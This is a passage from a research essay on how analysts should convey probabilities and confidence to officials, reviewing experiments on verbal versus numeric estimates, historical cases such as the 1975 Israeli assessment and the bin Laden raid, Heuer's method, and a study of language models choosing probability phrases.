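Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested several ways to reduce the confusion. Participants read about three military operations abroad, estimated probabilities from the analysts' judgements, and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Some saw only the phrases. Others also saw a table of probability ranges, a table whose ranges varied with the level of confidence, or a range in the text that varied in the same way. The ranges helped participants interpret the probability phrases but not the confidence levels. Participants did not give wider estimates when confidence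 was low, and their decisions did not properly reflect confidence either.

Explaining the source of the uncertainty worked better. In a third experiment, with 510 people, it made their approval of the operation match the analyst's confidence more closely. This supports giving a reason for low confidence, such as a lack of tests on the grid's control systems.

There is also evidence that officials can understand analysts' confidence. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser separated several things that analysts might mean by "confidence". Each had a distinct effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions, and in a second experiment even inexperienced forecasters could tell them apart. This does not necessarily contradict the other results, because people may be able to use the idea when someone explains it but not when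 they see only the word "low".

### Words that carry advice

Two phrases can express the same probability and still point readers towards different actions. An analyst who puts the probability of an attack on the grid at 12% could write "there is a small chance of an attack" or "an attack is unlikely". The first phrase sounds like a reason to prepare, because it draws attention to the attack and an official may start to think about how it could happen. The second sounds like a reason not to prepare, because it draws attention to the possibility that no attack will happen.

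The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property *directionality*. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when told its effect was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

On the American scale, the main phrases for anything below 45% are "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "almost no chance". All three direct attention away from the event, which suits a weather forecast better than a warning about a disaster that might justify precautions at 5%. Numbers usually direct attention toward the event, because "a 5% chance of a catastrophe" presents the catastrophe as something that could happen. So an agency that switched from words to numbers might make the same risk sound more pressing.

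Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, studied how directionality affects trust. Earlier experiments had found that forecasters kept more credibility if they used numbers, but had tested only forecasts that turned out wrong. Collins and Mandel also tested forecasts that turned out right. Their participants, 258 people in the first experiment and 601 in the second, imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser either called a large rise in the price "unlikely" or "likely", or gave its chance as a percentage (20% or 70% in the first experiment, 25% or 75% in the second). Participants imagined acting on the forecast, learned what the shares had done, and rated the adviser.

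The results were the same in both experiments:

| Forecast | What happened | Which adviser had more credibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | The shares rose | The one who gave a number, by 0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations |
| Low probability | The shares fell | The one who used a word, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations |
| High probability | Either | No significant difference |

Participants seem to have taken "unlikely" as advice not to buy. They gave the adviser credit when that advice proved right and blame when it proved wrong. A 20% chance is more ambiguous because some investors would buy at those odds, so the outcome affected the adviser's reputation less. "Likely" and "70%" both suggest buying, which would explain why it made no difference whether the adviser used the word or the number.

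In the second experiment, people who read "unlikely" thought it conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, while people who read "25%" thought the reverse. Their ratings of the adviser depended much more on whether the implied advice had worked out than on how accurate the probability was. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for the advice, they found no detectable relationship between accuracy and credibility.

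This gives analysts an awkward incentive to write "very unlikely" instead of "12%". If the probability of the grid attack is 12%, there will be no attack about seven times in eight, and the analyst who wrote "very unlikely" will then probably look better. If the attack did happen, she would lose more trust than the analyst who wrote "12%", and perhaps far more than an adviser who missed a rise in share prices. Both experiments used one story about a chance of profit, so they can't show how people would judge an analyst after a blackout.

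Words can also make a claim sound weaker. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) reports an experiment with about 2,300 people. Some of them read about a statistic that was uncertain at present and rated how uncertain it seemed. The average rating was 4.5 when the message described the uncertainty in words and 3.7 when it used numbers, the same as in the control group. The difference was smaller for uncertainty about the future, which matters more in a warning.

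Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should separate forecasts from advice, giving the forecasts as numbers and supporting the advice with explicit arguments. An analyst could write "12%" and then, if the minister wants a recommendation, explain why testing is or isn't worth its cost. The minister can then reject the advice without rejecting the estimate.

### When a language model chooses the words

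Analysts may increasingly ask AI models to turn forecasts into prose. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine language models on a simple version of this job. In one task, a model received 100 estimates of the probability of a catastrophic flood, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. It chose one of seven phrases for how likely the flood was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The researchers varied both the likelihood and the certainty, and repeated the test in other settings, including cancer diagnosis and gambling.

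They scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger words for larger numbers, and deducted points for phrases it never used. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always gave the same answer to the same question. Its choices were also close to the ranges experts attach to these phrases, with an average error of about eight percentage points. The next best model scored 0.78, and most of the others did much worse. Many of these were small models that a ministry would have little reason to choose.

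No model scored above 0.40 for certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the data. Giving them the exact summary figures did not help, so they had trouble choosing the words rather than working out the statistics.

The test may have been too harsh, however, because even the most uncertain predictions were quite precise. For an event with a probability of about 50%, the estimates had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a careful person might well have described all the predictions as fairly certain. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

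A model as good as GPT-5.4 could probably apply a fixed scale of likelihood more consistently than a group of analysts, but an official can still misread a phrase that the model has chosen correctly. The ministry could tell the model to keep the original number in the sentence, which would help the reader and make the model's mistakes easy to spot.

### From online volunteers to ministers

Most of the people in these experiments had no experience of reading intelligence and nothing at stake. The best recent evidence on professionals comes from *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025), which tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw a chart of 12 people who might belong to an insurgent group. The links between these people and the group were labelled with phrases, mostly from the British scale,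 for how likely each person was to belong. Participants marked each probability on a scale from 0% to 100%.

Their answers for the two commonest phrases were much better than those of the online panels:

| Readers | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues' readers of climate reports, 2012 | 44% | 54% |
| Wintle and colleagues' volunteers, some of whom saw the ranges | 29% | 73% |
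| Collins and Mandel's online panel | 48% | 63% |
| Mandel and Irwin's online panel, words only | About 50% | About 50% |
| Dhami and colleagues' Dutch analysts and cadets | 30% | 70% |

The last two rows are medians and the others are averages. The differences probably don't come only from expertise, since Wintle and colleagues' volunteers did about as well as the Dutch professionals. Both groups judged several phrases and could compare them, whereas each member of the two online panels judged only one. An official who reads intelligence every week has plenty of phrases to compare, so it would be wrong to assume that ministers can't tell "unlikely" from "likely".

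The Dutch participants had much more trouble with less familiar phrases. "Remote chance" means no more than about 5% on the British scale, but their median answer was 30%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%. They thought it more probable than "highly unlikely", although the scale ranks it lower. They put "realistic possibility" at 60%, when it officially means less than 50%. English was not their first language, which may explain some of this, but the same is true of many people who read NATO reports or an international assessment of AI. If an analyst described a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe as a "remote chance", a Dutch official who read the phrase as the median participant did would think the analyst meant 30%.

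When a phrase appeared again in the chart, participants gave it the same probability 84% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people, so a briefer could learn how a particular minister reads a phrase by asking once. Dhami and colleagues also tried replacing the words with darker or thicker lines, but this did not improve agreement, and about a fifth of participants took darker lines to mean a lower probability.

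Dhami and colleagues had no access to policymakers, but they cite an early study in which people who used intelligence assessments assigned lower numbers to probability terms than the analysts who wrote them did. If that is still true, ministers may underestimate risks that analysts describe in words. Political views may also affect how readers interpret these terms. Budescu and colleagues found that people's beliefs about climate change affected how they read the IPCC's phrases, although Wintle and colleagues found no link between general political orientation and how people read the phrases in intelligence reports.

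Unlike the volunteers, ministers can also ask the analyst what a word means, as the State Department official did in 1951. But he asked only by chance, days after the estimate had gone out, and a minister who feels sure they understood the word has no reason to ask.

The exact percentages from the online panels are therefore a poor guide to how often a minister would misread a warning. The ranking of the formats is more likely to hold for ministers, because putting numbers in the sentence worked better than providing a separate table in both climate and intelligence reports, on three different scales and in many countries. Busy officials are also unlikely to look up a table more often than volunteers whose only task was to work out what the words meant.

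## Do numbers change what officials decide?

An official may understand "12%" and still make the same decision she would have made after reading "very unlikely". Agencies that keep numbers out of their reports fear that numbers could make decisions worse, because a percentage looks like a measurement and officials may trust it too much and act too soon. Friedman and colleagues knew of no direct test of this fear in national security, so they ran one and published it in 2017 as *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*.

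### A hostage rescue in words and numbers

The researchers recruited 407 national security officials from two advanced military education programmes. Sixty-two percent were American officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels; 25% were civilians from the State Department, the intelligence agencies and similar bodies; and 13% were officers from other countries. Another 3,017 people took part online, which let the researchers compare officials with the public.

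In the first experiment, 208 of the officials and 1,458 of the online participants read three invented scenarios: a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike in Yemen and support for local forces in Afghanistan. Each scenario had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the probabilities either as words from a seven-term scale or as percentages near the middle of the range each word covered. The other 199 officials read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue, which included these estimates:

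| Event | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% |
| If they are there, special forces can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% |
| The enemy wounds or kills American soldiers | Even chance | 50% |
| The raid wounds or kills civilians | Unlikely | 35% |

Both versions warned that the estimates were subjective and that the analysts had incomplete information. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

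If numbers create a false impression of rigour, they could do harm by making officials more willing to act or less willing to wait for more information. They could also make good odds look better and bad odds look worse. In an earlier version of the paper, *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016) added that numbers might make officials more confident in their decisions.

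None of this happened. The table shows how much support for acting changed when participants read numbers instead of words.

| Participants | All scenarios | Hostage rescue, neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| First group of officials (208) | −0.10, not significant | −0.92 |
| Second group of officials (199) | Not tested | −0.81 |
| Online participants (1,458) | −0.45 | −0.98 |

Numbers did not significantly raise support for any of the proposed actions. They also did not make good odds seem better or bad odds seem worse, since their largest effect was in the neutral scenarios. In the second group of officials, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with numbers, and it also rose among the other participants. People who read numbers felt slightly more confident in their decisions, but the difference was not significant.

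The results for officials are too mixed to support Friedman and colleagues' broad conclusion that numbers make decision-makers less willing to support risky actions. Two separate groups were more cautious about the neutral hostage rescue when given numbers, so that result is probably not a fluke. But the first group showed no clear effect across all the scenarios taken together, and its support for the drone strike and the aid to local forces hardly changed. Only about 35 officials read each version of a scenario in each format, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

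Numbers may have made participants more cautious by letting them combine the estimates. The raid succeeds only if the hostages are at the compound and the soldiers can bring them out, and the probability of both is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. That is little better than a coin toss, which is hard to tell from "likely" and "very likely", and both versions warned that the hostages would almost certainly die if the raid failed. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether their participants thought more carefully or were simply reluctant to act on numbers. A further experiment could give some people the 52% directly. If they were as cautious as those who read the separate percentages, that would support the explanation that participants combined the estimates.

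This experiment is good evidence against the fear of false rigour, but it doesn't show how a number would affect an AI policy. In the hostage scenario, the risky choice was to act, and the main numbers gave the chances of success. In the grid example, the 12% describes the danger, and requiring tests is arguably the cautious choice. If the number made an official more cautious, they might therefore require testing at once or wait for better evidence that testing works.

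### Officials as forecasters

People did have trouble when they had to produce numbers themselves. In the second experiment, the first group of officials and 1,561 online participants answered 35 questions about foreign affairs. Most were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be killed or leave Syria within six months. Half of the participants answered with percentages and half with the seven terms.

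To score the two groups fairly, the researchers replaced each percentage with the average of all the percentages people had given within the same word's range, so someone who wrote 62% gained nothing from being more precise than someone who wrote "likely". The officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap online was 11%.

The cause was overconfidence. Officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used numbers, and 19 points away when they used words. Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time. If she always writes 80%, her expected Brier score is 0.16. If she always writes 95%, it is 0.1825, which is also 14% worse. Friedman and colleagues suggest that people using numbers may start from 100% and come down a little, while people using words express some doubt by choosing "very likely", which covers much lower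 probabilities.

The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap. Without the bottom quarter, the gap among officials fell to 5%, and among the better half there was no significant difference between words and numbers. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. The lowest term, "remote", covered everything up to 14%, but some people may have avoided it for a probability of 12% because it sounded too extreme. When the researchers tried other interpretations of the words, the officials' gap was between 6% and 11%.

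So an agency that suddenly told all its staff to write percentages might well get worse forecasts from some of them. The Canadian analysts who had used numbers for years were underconfident instead, and Friedman and colleagues cite evidence from the Good Judgment Project that an hour of training markedly reduces overconfidence. The risk of worse forecasts is therefore a better reason to train analysts and score their forecasts than to ban numbers. This risk matters more for AI catastrophe than for most subjects, because an untrained analyst who would have written "very unlikely" might write 1% with no good reason to prefer it to 10%.

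### Replacing "low confidence" with reasons

Readers tend to treat "low confidence" as if it meant "less likely". For *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser replaced the label with statements about three things:

- how much reliable evidence the analysts had
- how much they disagreed with one another
- how much their estimate could change if they investigated further

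They tested these statements on 223 officials at the National War College in August 2016. The officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and restrictions on air travel after reports of a plot. Each scenario gave one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart, and a favourable or unfavourable version of each statement. In the hostage rescue, for example, the analysts put the chance that the hostages were in the compound at either 60% or 75%, and reported either "little" reliable evidence or "a large amount".

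Officials supported action more when the probability was better, when the analysts agreed, and when further work was unlikely to change the estimate. Reliable evidence also seemed to raise support, but the effect just missed statistical significance. The reliability of the evidence mattered most when officials judged how hard the decision would be to defend in public.

They also seem to have reasoned sensibly about when to delay. The table shows how strongly they agreed, on average, that decision-makers should gather more information first, using the seven-point scale.

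| | The estimate could change substantially | The estimate is unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait if analysts expected to learn more, whether or not the analysts agreed with each other. If there was little left to learn, officials were more willing to act, but mainly when the analysts agreed.

This experiment can't show that the three statements work better than the label "low confidence", because no group read only the label. It does show that officials can use such statements without training. Duke's experiments also support using them, since an explanation of why confidence was low helped people more than the word alone did.

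A statement about how much an estimate could change is the most useful of the three for an official who must decide whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, call this the estimate's responsiveness and show that it has to fit the current estimate. Suppose tests on a replica control system would move the estimate for the grid attack from 12% to either 3% or 30%. The analysts must then think that 30% has one chance in three:

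(1/3 × 30%) + (2/3 × 3%) = 12%

If they think the two results are equally likely, their estimate today should be 16.5%. An analyst who writes "12%, and we expect tests to show that the danger is higher" contradicts herself.

Low confidence appears to have influenced at least one real decision. In 2007, American analysts were virtually certain that a nuclear reactor under construction at al-Kibar in Syria was for military use, but they couldn't find the other parts of a weapons programme. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, recalled telling President George W. Bush that he could therefore report such a programme only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that he would not strike. Waiting also carried little risk, because the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

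### An Israeli experiment in 1975

Israel's foreign ministry had tried giving its leaders numbers three decades earlier. The country's intelligence services had failed to foresee the war of 1973, in which more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers died, and the government was looking for new methods. In early 1975, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was trying to negotiate an agreement between Israel and Egypt. He passed on the CIA's judgement that failure would have dire consequences for the region. The Israeli foreign minister, Yigal Allon, doubted this and wanted his own assessment.

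Zvi Lanir, who ran the ministry's new research centre, asked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to help. They wanted to give leaders something like the dials in a cockpit, each showing the probability of an event that might seriously worry a minister, so that a change would be easy to notice (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006, *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*).

They chose 22 such events, including all-out war with Syria, a change of regime in Jordan and a Soviet threat to use nuclear weapons. Nineteen intelligence analysts, academics and ordinary ministry staff estimated how likely each event was by the end of 1975 if the talks succeeded and if they failed. Their interviews lasted three hours on average, and they gave reasons for their answers. The three groups gave similar estimates even though only the analysts had access to secret intelligence, and it was hard to tell from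 the answers who was a hawk and who was a dove.

The final report had fewer than 2,000 words. Its main finding was that failure would make war more likely, and the experts estimated that it would raise the chance of war with Syria by about 10%. The ministry's director-general replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman were shocked, because a tenth of the harm of an all-out war is enormous. If another war had killed as many Israeli soldiers as the last one, a rise of 10 percentage points in its probability would have meant about 230 more expected deaths.

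The director-general may have been less careless than he sounds. "A 10 percent increase" can also mean a rise from 20% to only 22%. Lanir and Kahneman meant percentage points, but their account doesn't show that he knew this. "War becomes 10 percentage points more likely, up from 20% to 30%" would have been harder to misread.

Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting". He then said the report had been unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments had surprised him and made him think more deeply. Lanir and Kahneman designed the report to expose differences between a leader's expectations and those of experts, so it partly succeeded by this standard. But they don't say that it changed Israel's position in the talks.

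When Lanir and Kahneman looked at the numbers again decades later, they found a serious fault. The experts had said that failure of the talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance that the regimes in Jordan or Saudi Arabia would fall. Yet a war would obviously have made those regimes less stable. Lanir and Kahneman think that instead of judging how likely a coup was if the talks failed, the experts answered the easier question of whether the failure would directly cause one.

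This is probably right, although the missing effect may have been small. If war raised the chance of a coup by 30 percentage points, making war 10 points more likely would add only 3 points to the chance of a coup. But the same mistake could cause a much larger error in a forecast about AI. An expert might say that a ban on exporting AI chips would not affect the chance of a cyberattack on the grid because the ban has no direct connection to the grid, and overlook how it would change AI progress abroad or relations with the country it targeted. Writing out the steps would make such an omission easier to spot.

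### Where "they need a story" comes from

People who prefer narrative to numbers often quote Kahneman: "No one ever made a decision because of a number. They need a story." The remark appears in *Bond of Brilliance* (Lewis, 2016), a magazine extract from Lewis's book about Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Looking back on the Israeli experiment some forty years later, Kahneman was explaining why he had given up on decision analysis, the attempt to turn important choices into explicit gambles.

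The anecdote has changed over the years. Lewis attributes the reply about a small difference to Allon, but Lanir and Kahneman had said it came from the director-general and described the minister as much more appreciative. In *The Undoing Project*, the London Review of Books' review of Lewis's book, officials dismiss a 10% chance of war, but the experts had estimated a 10% increase in that chance.

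The experiment can't support the remark, because Lanir and Kahneman did not give anyone a story to compare with the numbers, and only two readers' reactions are on record. In 2006, Kahneman concluded only that the readers had shown little interest in numerical judgements. He still preferred the short report, with its list of events and probabilities, to the usual intelligence essay. Whether people judge better with a causal account is a separate question, which researchers have tested with many more people.

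### The percentages before the bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011, President Obama asked his advisers for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA had found the compound by following a man it believed to be bin Laden's former courier, but the evidence was also consistent with other occupants, such as a different terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%. Michael Morell, one of the agency's most senior officials, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%.

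Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". He settled on about 50% and approved the raid, in which US forces found and killed bin Laden.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the advisers should have given Obama one combined number. If one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, and you draw from one without knowing which it is, your chance of a red marble is 60%, the same as from a single urn with 60% red marbles. Similarly, if estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the best single estimate is their average, 69%. The lowest figure came from a team told to be sceptical, so it probably deserved less weight, which would raise the average. In a radio interview on WUSF (2014), Friedman said Obama's 50% had in effect given most weight to the least credible estimates.

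The argument works only if all the analysts have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts start with a 5% estimate that one country will attack another. The first learns about secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the second learns about unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average of their estimates is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either analyst. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84%.

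Morell said that everyone in the bin Laden debate was looking at the same intelligence. People assessing an AI risk may have different evidence. For example, a company may have unpublished test results while an intelligence agency has secret reports about hackers' plans. Averaging their estimates could badly understate the danger, so they would need to share the evidence before combining the numbers.

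A better estimate would probably not have changed Obama's decision. He approved the raid when he thought the odds were even, so he would presumably also have approved it at the combined estimate of 69%. The higher figure would have mattered only if he had required a minimum probability between 50% and 69%.

The numbers did make a disagreement visible. When Obama asked why the estimates differed so much, Morell explained that recent successes had made the counterterrorism officers trust their methods, while his experience of the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Morell later wrote that this exchange played an important part in how Obama saw the choice. A single figure of 69% would have hidden the disagreement, so a president may need both the combined estimate and the reasons the individual estimates differ.

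Words might also have revealed the advisers' disagreement. Their estimates would range from "unlikely" to "almost certain" on the scale of probability terms that American intelligence agencies use today, and any president would ask about that range. But he would still have needed numbers to combine the estimates.

The probability also doesn't explain why Obama acted when he did. He had first heard about the compound in the autumn of 2010 and asked for more intelligence. By the spring, the agencies had run out of practical ways to learn who lived there, and every week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance or leave. According to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, the decisive change was that waiting would no longer improve the estimate. Obama also had political considerations. Kay writes in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama knew a failed mission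 to rescue American hostages in Tehran may have kept Jimmy Carter from winning a second term.

An official deciding whether to require AI testing is in a similar position. If trials on replica control systems will be ready in three months, she may reasonably wait for them. If the analysts have run every useful test and new models come out each month, the same 12% gives her a stronger reason to decide now.

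### Field experiments with research evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports randomised experiments on real policy in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

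That is a change in what governments did, which none of the survey experiments could measure. But Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard about the research with mayors who didn't, so the result can't show whether a number, a phrase or an explanation persuaded them. Reminder letters are also cheap, uncontroversial and easy for a mayor to introduce. A rule that delays the release of an AI model has powerful opponents, so better information may make much less difference to whether officials adopt it.

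In experiments run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, Vivalt and Coville (2023, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*) found that policymakers changed their beliefs more when a programme's results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. The policymakers also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If officials respond to news about AI in the same way, they will be slow to accept that a danger is greater than they thought, and an estimate with a wide range may affect them almost as much as one with a narrow range. However, the experiments measured beliefs about development programmes and did not compare words with numbers.

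In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2024) asked officials in American federal agencies how much various programmes were worth. The officials' answers depended surprisingly little on how much good a programme would do, such as how many people it would help. The answers depended more on this when officials saw two programmes side by side, or when a calculator converted the total cost into an annual cost per person affected.

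Officials who saw the plain version also had numbers, so the benefit came from choosing numbers that made the comparison easy. For the grid attack, that would mean showing the two $200 million measures side by side, with the expected loss each would avoid per dollar spent: $0.50 for testing AI models and $2 for spare transformers.

An official who sees only "12%" has to work this out herself, and the director-general's reply in 1975 suggests that some officials won't. But Toma and Bell's experiment measured how officials valued programmes, not what their agencies later paid for.

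A government could test warnings about AI by combining this design with the Brazilian one. It could send some local electricity companies the 12% estimate, others the phrase "very unlikely", and others a step-by-step explanation of how an attack would cause a blackout. It could then count how many companies in each group bought spare transformers.

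## Do causal explanations and hypothesis tests improve judgement?

A step-by-step account of a blackout might persuade an electricity company to buy spare transformers even if the analyst got the steps wrong. Advocates of causal models and hypothesis tests therefore need to prove both that analysts who use these methods judge more accurately and that officials who read the results make better decisions.

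Most research on accuracy concerns Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this general kind since 2004. A 2009 government manual calls Heuer's method "highly effective" for large amounts of data, but *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the manual cites no evidence for this.

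### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Heuer wanted to reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether his method does this. The same experiment appeared in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author.

The study used a real case, the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. Investigators never settled its cause. The crew might have rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device to kill himself and others. The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half of them had experience as intelligence analysts.

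Everyone read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. Half of the participants rated each item in Heuer's matrix as they read, while the rest filled in the matrix only at the end. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the three explanations. Cheikes and colleagues then checked whether people rated new evidence as more favourable to an explanation if they already believed it. In the table, 0 means that earlier beliefs had no influence on the ratings, and higher numbers mean more bias.

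| Participants | With Heuer's method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as analysts | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experience as analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The method greatly reduced the bias of people without experience but had no significant effect on the bias of experienced analysts. Each figure comes from only five to seven people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show whether anyone became more accurate, because nobody knows what caused the explosion.

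Later tests have given the method little more support. The Cabinet Office teaches its own version to British analysts, and in an experiment based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons, that version had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students either the method or general information about biases. Both groups chose more questions that could clear a suspect than questions that could incriminate him, so there was little bias for the method to remove. Only about a third of the students who learned the method said they had used the matrix. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), which reports a newer trial with 159 mock expert witnesses, still describes the evidence for the method as limited.

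### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested accuracy using a problem with a correct answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to learn and use Heuer's method or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

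The third column of this table shows the probabilities from Bayes' rule, assuming the characteristics are independent within each tribe. The last column shows the probabilities someone would get from the rule if they used all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability from the clues alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
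| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

The man most likely belonged to the Conda. Anyone who ignored the tribes' sizes would choose the Acanda, the least likely answer.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written working of the same 50 analysts. The two papers therefore report one experiment and should not count as independent evidence. The table combines their main results.

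| Result | With Heuer's method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between an analyst's ratings of the clues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that the method makes analysts worse. But it gives no sign of improvement either. Both groups did only a little better than guessing, which would pick the correct tribe about one time in four.

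The last row is the best result for Heuer's method, which made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful but did not improve their answers. His scoring rule is probably part of the reason. Analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with a hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings. Suppose hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks higher because its total is −1 and A's is −2. Yet if each of the first four items is three times as likely under A, and the fifth is three times as likely under B, Bayes' rule favours A by 27 to 1.

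Analysts who agree about the evidence can also reach different conclusions because they use the rating scale differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count somewhat more strongly against B. They all give A a total of −5. B's total could be −6, −5 or −3, depending on how often each analyst writes −2 instead of −1. The first analyst would then favour A, the second would find a tie and the third would favour B.

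Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of relying solely on evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which makes better use of the information. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. The training took half a day and the analysts averaged only 14 months in the job, which may explain these results. But this was the organisation's normal training, so the results are a fair guide to what an agency gets when it teaches the method this way.

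The tribe problem also put Heuer's method at a disadvantage, because the method gives no guidance about starting probabilities. It might do better when the hypotheses start out about equally likely, which is rarely the case with warnings about AI catastrophe. An analyst who asks only whether the evidence conflicts with a disaster, and never how rare such disasters are, could easily make the Acanda mistake.

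### Correcting and averaging the answers

The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Mandel and colleagues corrected them by finding the nearest set of probabilities that did. For example, they would change 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, to 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Averaging the answers of just two or three analysts gave much of the benefit of averaging.

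These are large improvements for very little work, but the analysts' original answers were poor. Guessing 25% for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical analyst's error after correction. Copying the population shares and ignoring all 12 clues would have given an error of 9.5 points, about the same as averaging all 50 analysts' answers.

Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme answers towards the middle. Unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, so the analysts did have some knowledge to pool. An agency could use both corrections on rival explanations of an AI incident, but it shouldn't expect to remove 61% of its errors.

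A short course in forecasting has better evidence behind it than Heuer's method. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training in how to avoid common biases improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each year of a four-year forecasting tournament. The participants forecast real political events, so in that respect the study is more relevant to the work of governments than the tribe experiment.

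### Networks that do the arithmetic

An analyst can keep Heuer's list of hypotheses and evidence but replace his scoring rule with a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. When someone enters new evidence, software uses Bayes' rule to update every probability in the diagram. The calculation includes starting probabilities and evidence both for and against a hypothesis.

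A network can also show that two items of evidence share a source. Suppose two reports describe a hostile state's malware in the grid, and each is four times as likely to appear if the malware exists as if it doesn't. An analyst who starts at 50% should move to 94% if the reports are independent, but to 80% if both repeat the same informant, because the second report then adds no evidence. In Heuer's matrix, the reports would normally fill two rows and count twice.

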